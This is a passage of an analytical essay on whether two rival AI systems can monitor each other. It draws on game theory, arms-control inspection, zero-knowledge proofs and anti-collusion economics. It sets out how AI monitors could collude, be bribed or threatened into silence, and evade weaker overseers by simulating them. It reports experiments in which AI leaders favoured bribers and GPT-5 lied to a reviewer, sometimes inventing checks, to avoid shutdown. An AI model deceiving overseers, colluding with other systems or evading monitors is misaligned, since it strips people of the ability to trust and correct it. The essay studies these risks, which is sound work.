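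Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, show why Saddam Hussein had reason to fear weapons inspections. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him.

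On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that were sensitive for this reason.

This is good evidence that fear of exposure was one of Iraq's motives. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. That is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist inspections that might become permanent.

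### What a refusal shows

Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might be protecting itself. If B refused to hand over its code, A would also have to judge whether B was hiding something or protecting itself.

B would have good reason to protect its code and weights (the numbers it acquired in training) even if it had never exceeded its limit. With them, A could run B in private until it found situations that B handles badly. A could also see how B would respond to an accusation and how far B would go in a negotiation. Suppose B would pay up to 10 points for extra computing power on a busy night, and lending it costs A 1 point. They might agree on a price of 5 or 6 if A doesn't know B's maximum, but A can hold out for nearly 10 if it has read that maximum in B's code.

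If honest systems had nothing to lose from inspection, they would all allow it, and a refusal would prove guilt. The next table shows what happens when some honest systems do have something to lose, assuming one system in ten cheats and every cheater refuses.

| Honest systems that refuse | Chance that a system that refuses is cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 60% | 16% |
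| All | 10% |

To interpret a refusal, A needs to know how often honest systems refuse. That depends on what they have to protect, but this is the information they are refusing to show. Looking at which requests B refuses may not help either. In Iraq, for example, the places that would have revealed the most about Saddam's security were also good places to hide weapons.

### Reasons to act first

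In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because fighting is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to a fight. He finds two main reasons why rational rivals might still fail to reach one. Each may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or there may be a commitment problem, in which at least one side would later gain by breaking the settlement.

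The 1904 war between Russia and Japan illustrates the first reason. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they made few concessions. Japan had much better intelligence, and its chief of staff put its chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan might have got a better offer by convincing Russia of these odds. But the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the war plan could have ruined it.

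Monitoring can correct this kind of mistake, but it can make commitment problems worse. Suppose A and B are dividing the whole pool, and either could try to seize all of it. Whoever attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 25 per cent of the pool in a fight. Attacking first is then worth 45 per cent of the pool, so both will keep the peace if each gets more than that. Suppose monitoring then shows each system the other's weak points, so the first attacker wins 90 per cent of the time. Attacking first is now worth 65 per cent of the pool, and no division can give that much to both.

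Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often rules out every settlement. He thinks it more often leaves fewer settlements to choose from, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

He considers changes in relative strength more important. Suppose A's monitoring shows that B will install better processors tomorrow. B's chance of winning a fight is p₁ tonight and will be p₂ from tomorrow on. Each night B demands a share of the pool, A accepts or fights, and the winner of a fight keeps the pool for good. B can't credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it is stronger. A then does better to attack tonight if:

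D·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − D)²

D is the discount factor, as before, and c is A's cost of fighting, measured in nights' use of the whole pool. If D is 0.95, c is 4 and p₁ is 50 per cent, A should attack if p₂ will be more than about 54 per cent. This small rise is enough because A's loss would last indefinitely, while the most B can offer tonight is one night's use of the pool. If B's chance of winning grew by only 3 percentage points a night, B could compensate A for each rise as it happened, and A would have no reason to attack.

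As Fearon emphasises, the declining side in this model attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects to be attacked later. It understands its rival correctly, so better information wouldn't prevent the fight. If A had not seen that new processors were coming, it would have had no reason to act tonight, so an honest B has another motive for secrecy.

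Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. B might share the new processors with A or install them gradually. The firms may also be able to limit B's future demands with a contract that a court could enforce. Rival states usually have no such court. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

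### Disclosure with conditions

An inspector that both sides trust could see everything and report only whether B complied. Coe and Vaynman suggest this, but warn that a rival might infiltrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) ask what rivals could do without a trusted third party. In their example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory, and the two go to war if the second refuses. The second country knows whether its army is weak or strong, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Suppose a sneak attack on the right place would gain the first country 1 point, and an attack on the wrong place would lose it 2. If the first country has to guess, it would lose half a point on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors assessing the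 army would also discover the weak point.

A strong country can prove its strength only by letting inspectors in, which would expose it to a sneak attack, so it keeps them out. If its rival thinks it is probably weak, the rival offers too little, and they go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed itself to do:

1. Each player chooses a "device", a binding rule that determines what it will disclose and how it will act. The rule can depend on the other players' devices.
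2. The devices are compared before anyone discloses a secret.
3. If every player has chosen the agreed device, all of them disclose their secrets and carry out the agreed plan. In the example, the plan would be a fair division of the territory and no sneak attack.
4. If one player has chosen a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it. They can still share their secrets with each other to make the punishment more effective.

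A player that wants to learn the weak point and then attack would have to choose a different device, so it would never learn it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players with such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect under the harshest punishment, including every such outcome in which no player could do better without making another worse off.

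They also show how programs could do this without identical code. Their program resembles the one that complies unconditionally 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent. The random element leaves it slightly exploitable. If that element had a probability of 1 per cent, a cheat could gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

The assumptions are demanding, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say no present AI system or human institution meets them. Each side has to be sure that the device it sees really controls its rival. Secrets may also leak from the code the two sides exchange. One proposed remedy is a sealed box in which copies of the two systems read each other's full code and report only what their devices decide. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else that the other side had refused to disclose. The game also ends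 after one set of decisions, whereas A might remember B's weak point for years, so A's commitment would have to last as long as the information was useful.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

If B can prove that it complies without revealing its secrets, it has less need to control how A uses them. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposes a physical version for arms inspectors, who must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design, and explains the idea with marbles.

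Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, and uses a different number for each pair.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
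4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals match, so do the bags.

Bob learns almost nothing about the number in the bags because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten. Repeating the procedure would cut her chance of success to one in a hundred.

For warheads, neutron detectors replace the buckets. An inspector would compare the warhead with a reference warhead known to be genuine. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with identical random numbers from 0 to 7, and each detector starts again from 0 after reaching 7. If a detector starts at 5 and the measurement adds 4, it reads 1. The inspector learns nothing from this reading, because any measurement could have produced it. But if the warheads are the same, the two sets of readings will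 match apart from statistical noise. In Glaser and colleagues' simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

The inspector also has to know that the host loaded both sets identically. Glaser (2015) presented a later version in which the inspector randomly decides which set to use on which warhead. One round gives 50 per cent confidence, and five give 95 per cent. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues have since compared real objects without revealing sensitive information. The method still needs a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A and B have no equivalent, because there is no AI system that everyone knows to be honest and that B should match.

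### What researchers can verify about AI

A zero-knowledge proof about an AI system needs a precise claim. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a firm prove how well a secret model scores on an auditor's tests. The firm publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test material only after that, so the firm can't adjust the model to suit it. The firm then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the claimed score.

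Liang and colleagues timed the main operations but not a complete audit. Producing the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking them took less than half a second. The auditor learns the model's architecture, but the proof doesn't show how the firm trained the model. It also covers only the chosen tests, so it would miss a plan set off by some other trigger.

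Other proofs can show that a particular answer came from a particular model, which would help A confirm that B was running the program its firm had committed to. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, but that the proofs take far too much computing power for the most advanced ones. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that checks a few random parts of the computation. It takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but shows only that the answer is approximately right. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system for proving that a firm followed a training procedure, but it needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image-recognition network.

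The limit on computing power may not need cryptography. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for cloud providers to count the hours each customer uses their chips and issue warnings as the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If an independent company ran the pool that A and B share, it could do the same for them.

A meter can also check what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into one AI chip and compared it with recordings of permitted work. The method detected nearly all the forbidden training, including training Kimpson had disguised, and raised few false alarms. But it relies on the recordings being genuine. Kimpson also used a small model and didn't test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector.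 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data going in and out of a group of chips for later checking, but so far the device is only a schematic design.

Meters of this kind only cover chips that have been declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that they can't rule out work in secret data centres. If rivals don't trust the meters, they may have to show each other everything their chips are doing or switch the chips off, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Showing everything would bring back the exposure that the meters were meant to avoid.

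The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on what B has to prove. Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Hours of computing on known chips are more like warships, because A can verify them while learning little else about B. To find out whether B has a plan to seize the pool, A would need to see much more of B's code and reasoning, and no existing proof could give A the answer while keeping the rest secret.

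## When the two watchers make a deal

A may collude with B by keeping quiet, even when it has good evidence that B has exceeded its limit. B may be ignoring A's overruns in return, or it may have bribed or threatened A.

A pact of silence benefits A and B only if others bear most of the harm. In the inspection game, both systems were worse off when neither checked the other. But if the overruns mostly slow down other users of the pool, A and B can both gain.

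### What silence is worth

Suppose the pact lets each system gain s points a night. Each night there is a probability h that the pact comes to light, because the other system betrays it or an outsider discovers it. A system that has kept silent then loses L points, and the pact ends. With D as the discount factor, staying silent is worth:

V = [(1 − h)·s − h·L] / [1 − D(1 − h)]

The pact holds as long as V is at least as large as the reward for reporting. In the table below, s is 2, L is 8 and D is 0.95.

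| Chance of exposure each night | Reward needed to break the pact |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 points |
| 2% | 26 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 20% | Any reward |

A reward of 20 points would break the pact if the chance of exposure were 5 per cent, but not if it were 2 per cent. The planted tests in Rahman's contract don't help, because B can tell A which overruns the auditor ordered, and A can report those for the reward and hide the rest.

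Suspicion alone can destroy a pact. Suppose the reward is 20 points and A thinks the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, so it stays silent. If A later raises its estimate to 10 per cent, silence is worth only 7 points and A should report at once. B can work this out too, which gives it a reason to report first.

However, A may incriminate itself by reporting B. If A loses 8 points for its own past overruns, a reward of 20 leaves it with 12, less than the 15 it gets from the pact. Competition authorities solve this problem by offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* reports that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros this way, and proposes similar immunity for AI agents, with smaller benefits for those that report later. But developers can easily copy or modify an AI agent, so a system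 banned for colluding might return as a slightly different model, and the penalties would probably have to fall on the firms.

### Would capable systems find such a deal?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems. If he is right, people could have untrusted AI systems check each other's answers. He recommends using many systems with different histories and opposing goals, and arranging them so that collusion fails unless all of them take part. He also recommends limiting the channels they communicate through, having them make single decisions instead of a long series that others can observe, and giving them little information about the wider situation. Drexler thinks these choices also make sense for ordinary engineering reasons. For example, a developer seeking reliable answers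 will want several different critics, any one of which could expose a deception.

A secret is much less likely to hold among many systems than between two if each system decides independently whether to keep it. If each keeps it with a probability of 90 per cent, two systems both keep it 81 per cent of the time, but twenty all keep it only 12 per cent of the time. If the systems are copies of one model, however, they may all make the same decision, and twenty could keep the secret almost as reliably as two.

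Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the plan to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight among themselves, and they reward anyone who informs on a plot from a chest of treasure. This works only until the sociopaths can seize the chest. In terms of the formula, a reward gives the systems no reason to report once they can take it without reporting, and the gain from silence may be enormous if they expect to divide the world's resources between them.

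In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AIs could ensure that a deal is kept by inspecting each other's minds for honesty, or by together building a third AI that both trust. Either method could reduce the risk of betrayal to almost nothing. The first resembles how FairBot inspects other programs, but modern AI systems are far harder to interpret.

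Yudkowsky has told Drexler that highly capable systems would look for a strategy their designers hadn't considered, and that they could cooperate without sharing any goals, as long as each preferred a deal to a fight. He accepts that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but doubts that current training methods could produce such a pair.

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of system each side has in mind. Drexler's systems perform limited tasks and needn't have lasting goals, whereas Yudkowsky's pursue goals of their own and can reason about the other systems even if nobody has told them much. Drexler also argues only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so he could be right even if a particular arrangement fails.

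### Drexler's list applied to a pair

The next table applies Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion easier to A and B.

| Condition that makes collusion easier | Does it apply to A and B? |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | Yes, only two |
| The deal survives if some refuse to join | No, either can end it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Partly. Rival firms built them, but both gain from silence |
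| They can communicate freely | Largely, because each regularly receives the other's logs |
| They make repeated decisions and can observe each other's | Yes, every night |
| They all know these facts | Yes, because the agreement sets them out |

Only one condition clearly fails, and it offers limited protection because each system has just one partner to persuade. Drexler may be right about large groups of specialised systems, but his argument gives little reason to trust two systems that watch each other closely over a long period.

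The firms could make the arrangement more like the ones he recommends by wiping A's memory every morning, or by sending B's log to several different systems that don't know about each other. A system that cared only about tonight would compare the reward with a gain of at most 2 points, so even a small reward would break the pact. But a watcher without memory couldn't notice that B had slightly too many overlong jobs, because that takes hundreds of jobs to establish. It also couldn't punish B tomorrow for cheating today. An independent auditor would have to keep the records and impose the penalties. Limits on communication can also fail, as they did before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

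### Threats against a monitor

If B can threaten A, it doesn't need to offer A anything. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) cites eBay, where 99.1 per cent of feedback was positive because people feared retaliation for complaining. It also mentions Kenyan communities that may have kept quiet about serious corruption in a World Bank programme for fear of losing later projects.

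In one model, an authority relies on a monitor's reports but can't verify them. Before the monitor reports, the party being monitored threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the authority intervenes. That party can't see the report, so it has to judge from the authority's actions whether the monitor has reported it.

Here is how their worked example would apply to A, B and an auditor:

- B gains 5 points by cheating, but loses 10 if it cheats and the auditor visits.
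- If B cheats and the auditor visits, A gains 4 points if it reported the cheating and 1 if it didn't.
- If the auditor visits an honest B, A loses 2 points and B loses nothing.
- B can harm A in revenge, but each point of harm costs B 20.

Suppose the auditor visits whenever A reports cheating, and only then. B threatens to do A slightly more than 4 points of harm if the auditor ever comes. A would now lose by reporting, so it says that B complied. The auditor never visits, so B keeps its 5 points and never has to carry out the threat, which would have lost it a great many points.

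Now suppose the auditor visits after half of all reports of cheating and 5.2 per cent of all-clears. A visit no longer proves that A reported B. To keep A silent, B has to threaten it with about 4.35 points of harm, and has to carry out the threat on the 5.2 per cent of nights when the auditor visits even though A obeyed. B loses 87 points each time it retaliates, or about 4.5 points a night on average, and loses another 0.5 points a night from the visits themselves. These losses cancel the 5 points that B gains by cheating. B does no better by letting A report, because it then loses 10 points half the time. Slightly more frequent visits would make honesty strictly better for B.

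If the auditor visited after every report but still after only 5.2 per cent of all-clears, B would gain about 0.2 points by cheating and silencing A. A visit would be a clearer sign that A had talked, so B could silence A with a smaller threat. Visiting after 5.4 per cent of all-clears would restore deterrence. In this example, most of the protection comes from visiting after some all-clears, and ignoring half the reports saves only a few unnecessary visits.

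Chassang and Padró i Miquel proved more generally that interventions must respond only weakly to reports. Once an intervention is a clear enough sign that the monitor complained, everyone who gains from corruption becomes corrupt, and everyone whom intervention would hurt silences their monitor.

They also showed that an auditor cannot infer how much corruption there is from the number of complaints under a single policy, since an absence of complaints might mean that the systems are honest or that the monitors are frightened. To find out more, the auditor could raise both rates of visiting in the same proportion across many pairs of systems. In the model, this can only reduce cheating, and any change in the number of reports means that cheating has fallen. They therefore advise first giving monitors enough cover to complain, then intervening more often while keeping the ratio between the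 two rates the same.

The advice needs care when the monitor is a rival, because A's firm may gain when the auditor visits an honest B. The uncertainty protects A whether it lies or tells the truth, so an honest B might threaten A to prevent false reports. If visits burden honest systems, more visits after all-clears can increase cheating by making honesty less attractive.

Mutual monitoring also makes it harder to hide who complained. B reads A's logs, so the logs mustn't show that A has filed a report. If B's firm had A's code, it might run the code on the night's evidence and learn what A would have reported. B could then enforce A's silence using the same access it uses to check A.

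### Hiding what a monitor earns

Preventing bribery calls for a different kind of secrecy. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models a monitor that loses its wage, w, if the authority discovers a false report, which happens with probability q. Lying therefore loses the monitor q·w on average, so it accepts any bribe larger than that.

Suppose, as in the inspection game, that B gains 2 points from an unreported overrun and ends up 8 points down if A reports it. An auditor discovers one false all-clear in ten. If A always stands to lose 20 points when it is caught, it loses an average of 2 points by lying. B then has to pay A at least 2 points to stay silent, which uses up B's whole gain. Any smaller wage for A would leave B with a profit, so the auditor has to pay A 20 points every night to prevent the deal.

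The auditor can deter B with much less by keeping the wage secret. On one night in five, it puts 20 points at stake, and on the other nights it puts up nothing. It tells A which kind of night it is, but not B. B now has two main options:

- It can offer slightly more than 2 points, which A always accepts, but this costs B more than it gains.
- It can offer almost nothing, which A accepts four times in five. B gains 2 points on those nights and loses 8 on the fifth, for an average of zero.

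Neither is worthwhile, and the auditor's average payment has fallen from 20 points to 4. Ortner and Chassang also found the best possible scheme, which spreads the wages between 0 and 20 and here lowers the average to about 2.15.

They compare this with Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as inspectors of electrical work and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who knew that some inspectors were police had to either offer a bribe large enough that any inspector would accept it or risk arrest by offering a smaller one.

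The savings are large because the example assumes that A has no other reason to refuse bribes. If monitors differ in how much they dislike lying, and B can't tell how much A does, a secret wage may add little or even make bribery easier. Random wages help if most monitors dislike lying only slightly and progressively fewer dislike it more strongly. If stronger dislikes are more common, a fixed wage is better. The scheme also assumes that A reports honestly when nobody bribes it, even on nights when it has nothing at stake.

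A must also have no way to prove its wage to B, because on a night with nothing at stake, A would gain by showing B that it was cheap to bribe. Two systems that read each other's records and reasoning might find it easy to prove such things. To keep the wage secret, the auditor would have to store it somewhere B couldn't inspect, and even then A might find a convincing way to reveal it.

### Bribery games with AI leaders

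*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, November 2026) reports on 4,320 games in which AI agents could bribe the agent that was supposed to police them. All the agents in a game used the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, except that some games included one scripted player.

Each game had five players and lasted 15 rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 and divided the result equally. A player therefore got back only 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what it put in, although the group gained. One player served as leader throughout and could fine the others. Nobody received the fines, so every fine reduced the group's earnings.

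Baltaji and Varshney compared games with fines only, games in which players could also make private payments, and games with payments and an adversary. The adversary was a simple script that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Leaders could accept a payment and still fine the player who made it, whereas in an earlier version of the game for human players, accepting a bribe ruled out punishing the briber.

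In half the games, the players saw everyone's past contributions and fines, any offers to the leader, and whether the leader accepted. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own earnings. They told some leaders to maximise the group's earnings as well, and others to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

The table shows the group's average earnings per round. A group would average 50 points if nobody contributed or paid fines, and 125 if everybody contributed everything.

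| Leader | Fines only, no disclosure | Payments, no disclosure | Payments, disclosure | Adversary, no disclosure | Adversary, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT, own and group | 84.8 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT, group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude, own and group | 75.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
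| Claude, group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

GPT leaders gave smaller fines to players who offered them money. When offers were private and the leader had only its own earnings to consider, it fined players who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they made no offer and 1.8 if they did. Telling the leader to put the group first lowered these fines to 2.3 and 0.7, but didn't remove the favouritism.

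When another GPT player contributed nothing, offered the leader a bribe and escaped a fine, it did the same in the next round at least three-quarters of the time. When the leader turned down a bribe, the player who had offered it contributed between 1.2 and 2.9 points more in the next round, so refusing bribes improved behaviour.

Claude players almost never offered bribes, and Claude leaders usually did not favour the few who did. But when private payments became possible, Claude leaders with no instruction about the group raised their fines by about a quarter, even though hardly anyone was bribing them. Contributions fell by 16 per cent, and the group earned 11.5 per cent less.

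The GPT groups earned more than the matching Claude groups in every condition, despite the bribery. A monitor can therefore refuse bribes and still do its job badly. Baltaji and Varshney distinguish between the integrity of enforcement, which private gain can corrupt, and its calibration, or whether fines encourage enough cooperation to justify what they destroy.

### What disclosure did

Without an adversary, disclosing the payments lowered earnings by 7 per cent under GPT leaders that pursued only their own earnings, and raised them by 9 per cent under Claude leaders that put the group first. The other four differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

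Once the adversary joined, disclosure lowered average earnings under all six kinds of leader. The drop was statistically significant for all except the GPT leader that put the group first, and ranged from 4.5 to 15 per cent. Under GPT leaders that pursued only their own earnings, the other members' average contribution fell from 6.3 to 3.2 points. Members of the GPT groups also offered their leaders 9 to 16 times as much as before, although the earlier offers were at most about 0.05 points a round.

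Any group will earn less if one of its five members contributes nothing. Baltaji and Varshney estimated how much earnings would have fallen if everyone else had behaved as before, and subtracted this from the actual loss. Under GPT leaders, the remaining loss was 2 to 9 per cent of earnings without disclosure and 11 to 17 per cent with it. For Claude, it was at most 7 per cent without disclosure and 12 to 14 per cent with it. One Claude group did slightly better than the estimate when the records were private.

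Disclosure probably hurt the GPT groups by showing players that a free rider could escape punishment for one point a round. In the Claude groups, seeing a free rider may have been discouraging even when the leader fined it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it disclosed the players' contributions and the leader's decisions together. The players also had no way to replace a corrupt leader. If customers could see that A was overlooking B's overruns but couldn't do anything about it, other users of the pool might start making deals of their own.

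The results apply only indirectly to A and B. The leader in these games watched four other players, and nobody could fine the leader. The adversary never changed its offer, and no game mixed the two models. The games give good evidence that an AI monitor can favour those who pay it, even when it is instructed to put the group first. They are weaker evidence on whether two equal monitors would form a lasting pact.

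### When openness weakens a pact

Disclosure can also damage cooperation that the public wants to end. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, ask why some cartels hid their members' figures from each other, even though economists generally expect openness to help a cartel catch cheats. Makers of isostatic graphite, for example, passed around a calculator on which each firm secretly entered its sales, so they learned only the total.

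Several such cartels had divided the market, with each firm staying out of its rivals' home territories. A firm would quickly notice a rival selling in its territory, so detailed figures did little to expose cheating. But the figures would have shown each firm when demand in a rival's territory was high and selling there would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that under these conditions, a cartel is easier to sustain when its members know less about each other. They found only weak statistical evidence that real cartels follow this pattern. The result also depends on how easily members can detect cheating. The lysine cartel set sales quotas, which its members could hardly have enforced without each other's figures.

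The same effect could weaken a pact between A and B. Suppose silence is worth 15 points to A, and the reward for reporting B is 5 points for a small overrun and 20 for a large one. If A can tell only that B has exceeded its limit, and both sizes are equally likely, A expects 12.5 points from reporting and stays silent. If A can see the size in B's log, it does better to report the large overruns.

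A and B might therefore ask for less detailed logs to protect their deal, but honest systems might also ask for them to protect themselves.

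## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

Few studies have had two rival AI systems monitor each other and punish what they find. The bribery games came fairly close, but nobody could punish the monitoring agent. Most other evidence addresses only one part of the problem, such as whether AI systems lie to an AI overseer or whether fines change their behavior.

### Lying to an AI overseer

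In the inspection game, B's honesty depends only on what B can gain and lose, but in practice it may also depend on who receives the report. In a small experiment from July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 played Alex, an AI that led a team at a fictional analytics firm. Alex had wrongly dismissed a warning that could have prevented a failure, and had to explain itself to a human or AI reviewer. If it told the truth, the firm might shut it down or give it less responsibility. According to the prompt, the reviewer would believe Alex's account and act on it at once, so lying to a human was no riskier than lying to an AI.

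GPT-5 deceived the reviewer in 94 per cent of runs when the reviewer was an AI and in 56 per cent when the reviewer was human. In a variant, the reviewer was always an AI, but a company director who took no part in the review announced it. GPT-5 deceived the reviewer in 90 per cent of runs when the director was an AI and in 58 per cent when the director was human, with 50 runs each. Its honesty seems to have depended less on who read the report than on whether the review had a human's backing.

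The type of deception also differed. GPT-5 only left out its own part in the failure when the reviewer was human, but when the reviewer was an AI, about half of the deceptive reports invented something, such as a check that never took place. This comparison rests on only about 20 reports of each kind. A second scenario, in which Alex could inflate its team's performance figures, produced a similar pattern.

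GPT-5 is the only model with usable results. Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.5 recognised too often that they were in a test, and Claude 4.0 lied in at least 95 per cent of runs whoever the reviewer was. Both scenarios also gave Alex a strong reason to lie and no chance of getting caught, so the percentages don't predict how often B would lie to A. But if the difference between human and AI reviewers holds for other models, B is likely to be less honest with A than with a human inspector. The firms could have B address its reports to a named person even if only A reads them. Going by these figures, that would help, but B would still deceive more often than not when so strongly tempted.

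### Overseeing a stronger rival

A monitoring system may also fail to notice deception because the system it monitors is more capable. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games between an overseer and an untrusted system, and estimated how the result depends on each side's ability. They rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 10 of every 11 points.

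When the monitored system was 400 points stronger than its overseer, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 per cent in a debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10 per cent in a game about finding sabotage in computer code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The chances were lower against even stronger systems.

If these were chances of catching an overrun, only the first would reach the 20 per cent needed to deter B. A large gap in ability would therefore make mutual monitoring one-sided, since B could keep A honest while cheating freely. However, the debate had a judge, so it resembles A arguing its case before an auditor more than A checking B alone.

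The figures come from games between models that are now outdated, and they vary too much from game to game to apply directly to log-reading. Li and colleagues' monitor reduced deception even when it was weaker than the agent, perhaps because it could read the agent's full record.

B can also gain an advantage by predicting what its monitor will do. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites a test by Kutasov and co-authors of safeguards on an AI agent that might be trying to do harm. Making the agent redo suspicious actions and passing critical ones to a trusted model raised safety from 50 to 96 per cent. Attackers that could simulate the monitor did substantially better, although passing on critical actions still worked well. If B's firm had A's code, B could simulate A in the same way.

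### Warnings and small fines

Even a capable monitor is of little use if the other system behaves the same whether or not it is watched. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this with two copies of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The copies couldn't talk to each other, but each saw the other's past prices. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopoly would have charged $1.93.

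The researchers measured collusion by the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the two agents obtained. In every row of the table, the agents were also told to maximise profit.

| Condition | Average price | Share of the monopoly's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.67 | 44% (± 14) |
| Warning that someone will monitor behaviour | $1.62 | 28% (± 18) |
| Warning that someone will monitor thoughts | $1.72 | 44% (± 23) |
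| Both warnings | $1.57 | 28% (± 15) |
| Fines from a "Warden" agent | $1.64 | 39% (± 22) |

The warning about behaviour cut collusion by about a third, but the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. The warning about thoughts made no difference on average, but it led to significantly more collusion when the researchers had hinted to the agents that they should cooperate on prices.

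Nobody was watching in the warning conditions, so these results show only how the model responded to being told it was watched. The Warden did impose fines, but they were only a few per cent of profits. Fines that small give a profit-maximising firm little reason to stop colluding, so the result matches what the inspection game would predict. According to the paper, Syrnikov and co-authors got a larger improvement from penalties in a game where firms choose how much to produce, although profits stayed above the competitive level there too.

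The model's limited ability also makes the results hard to interpret. When the researchers told it to avoid collusion, it raised its average price to $1.90 and earned less, which suggests it was more confused than defiant. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, followed similar instructions better. Reading the small model's reasoning would not have helped a monitor much, since none of seven AI judges could tell from it when the researchers had made the model more or less collusive.

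### Reporting and punishment in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested punishment among AI agents in a rebuilt version of Emergence World, a simulated town where ten agents work, talk, vote and can commit crimes (punching, intimidation, theft and arson). They used the same Grok model for every agent because a Grok town had been the most violent in the original simulation. One agent, Anchor, had a profile instructing it to "manufacture productive conflict".

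In some runs, agents could report crimes, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. When the evidence came from witnesses, a genuine report had a fixed chance of being proven, taken from Australian police statistics, such as 30 per cent for a punch. When agents signed a record of every action, every genuine report could be proven. At first, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime. Few did, so the researchers later allowed reports from anywhere. Each row below covers five runs.

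| Condition | Crimes per day | Reports | Proven reports | Crimes against reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 12.7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
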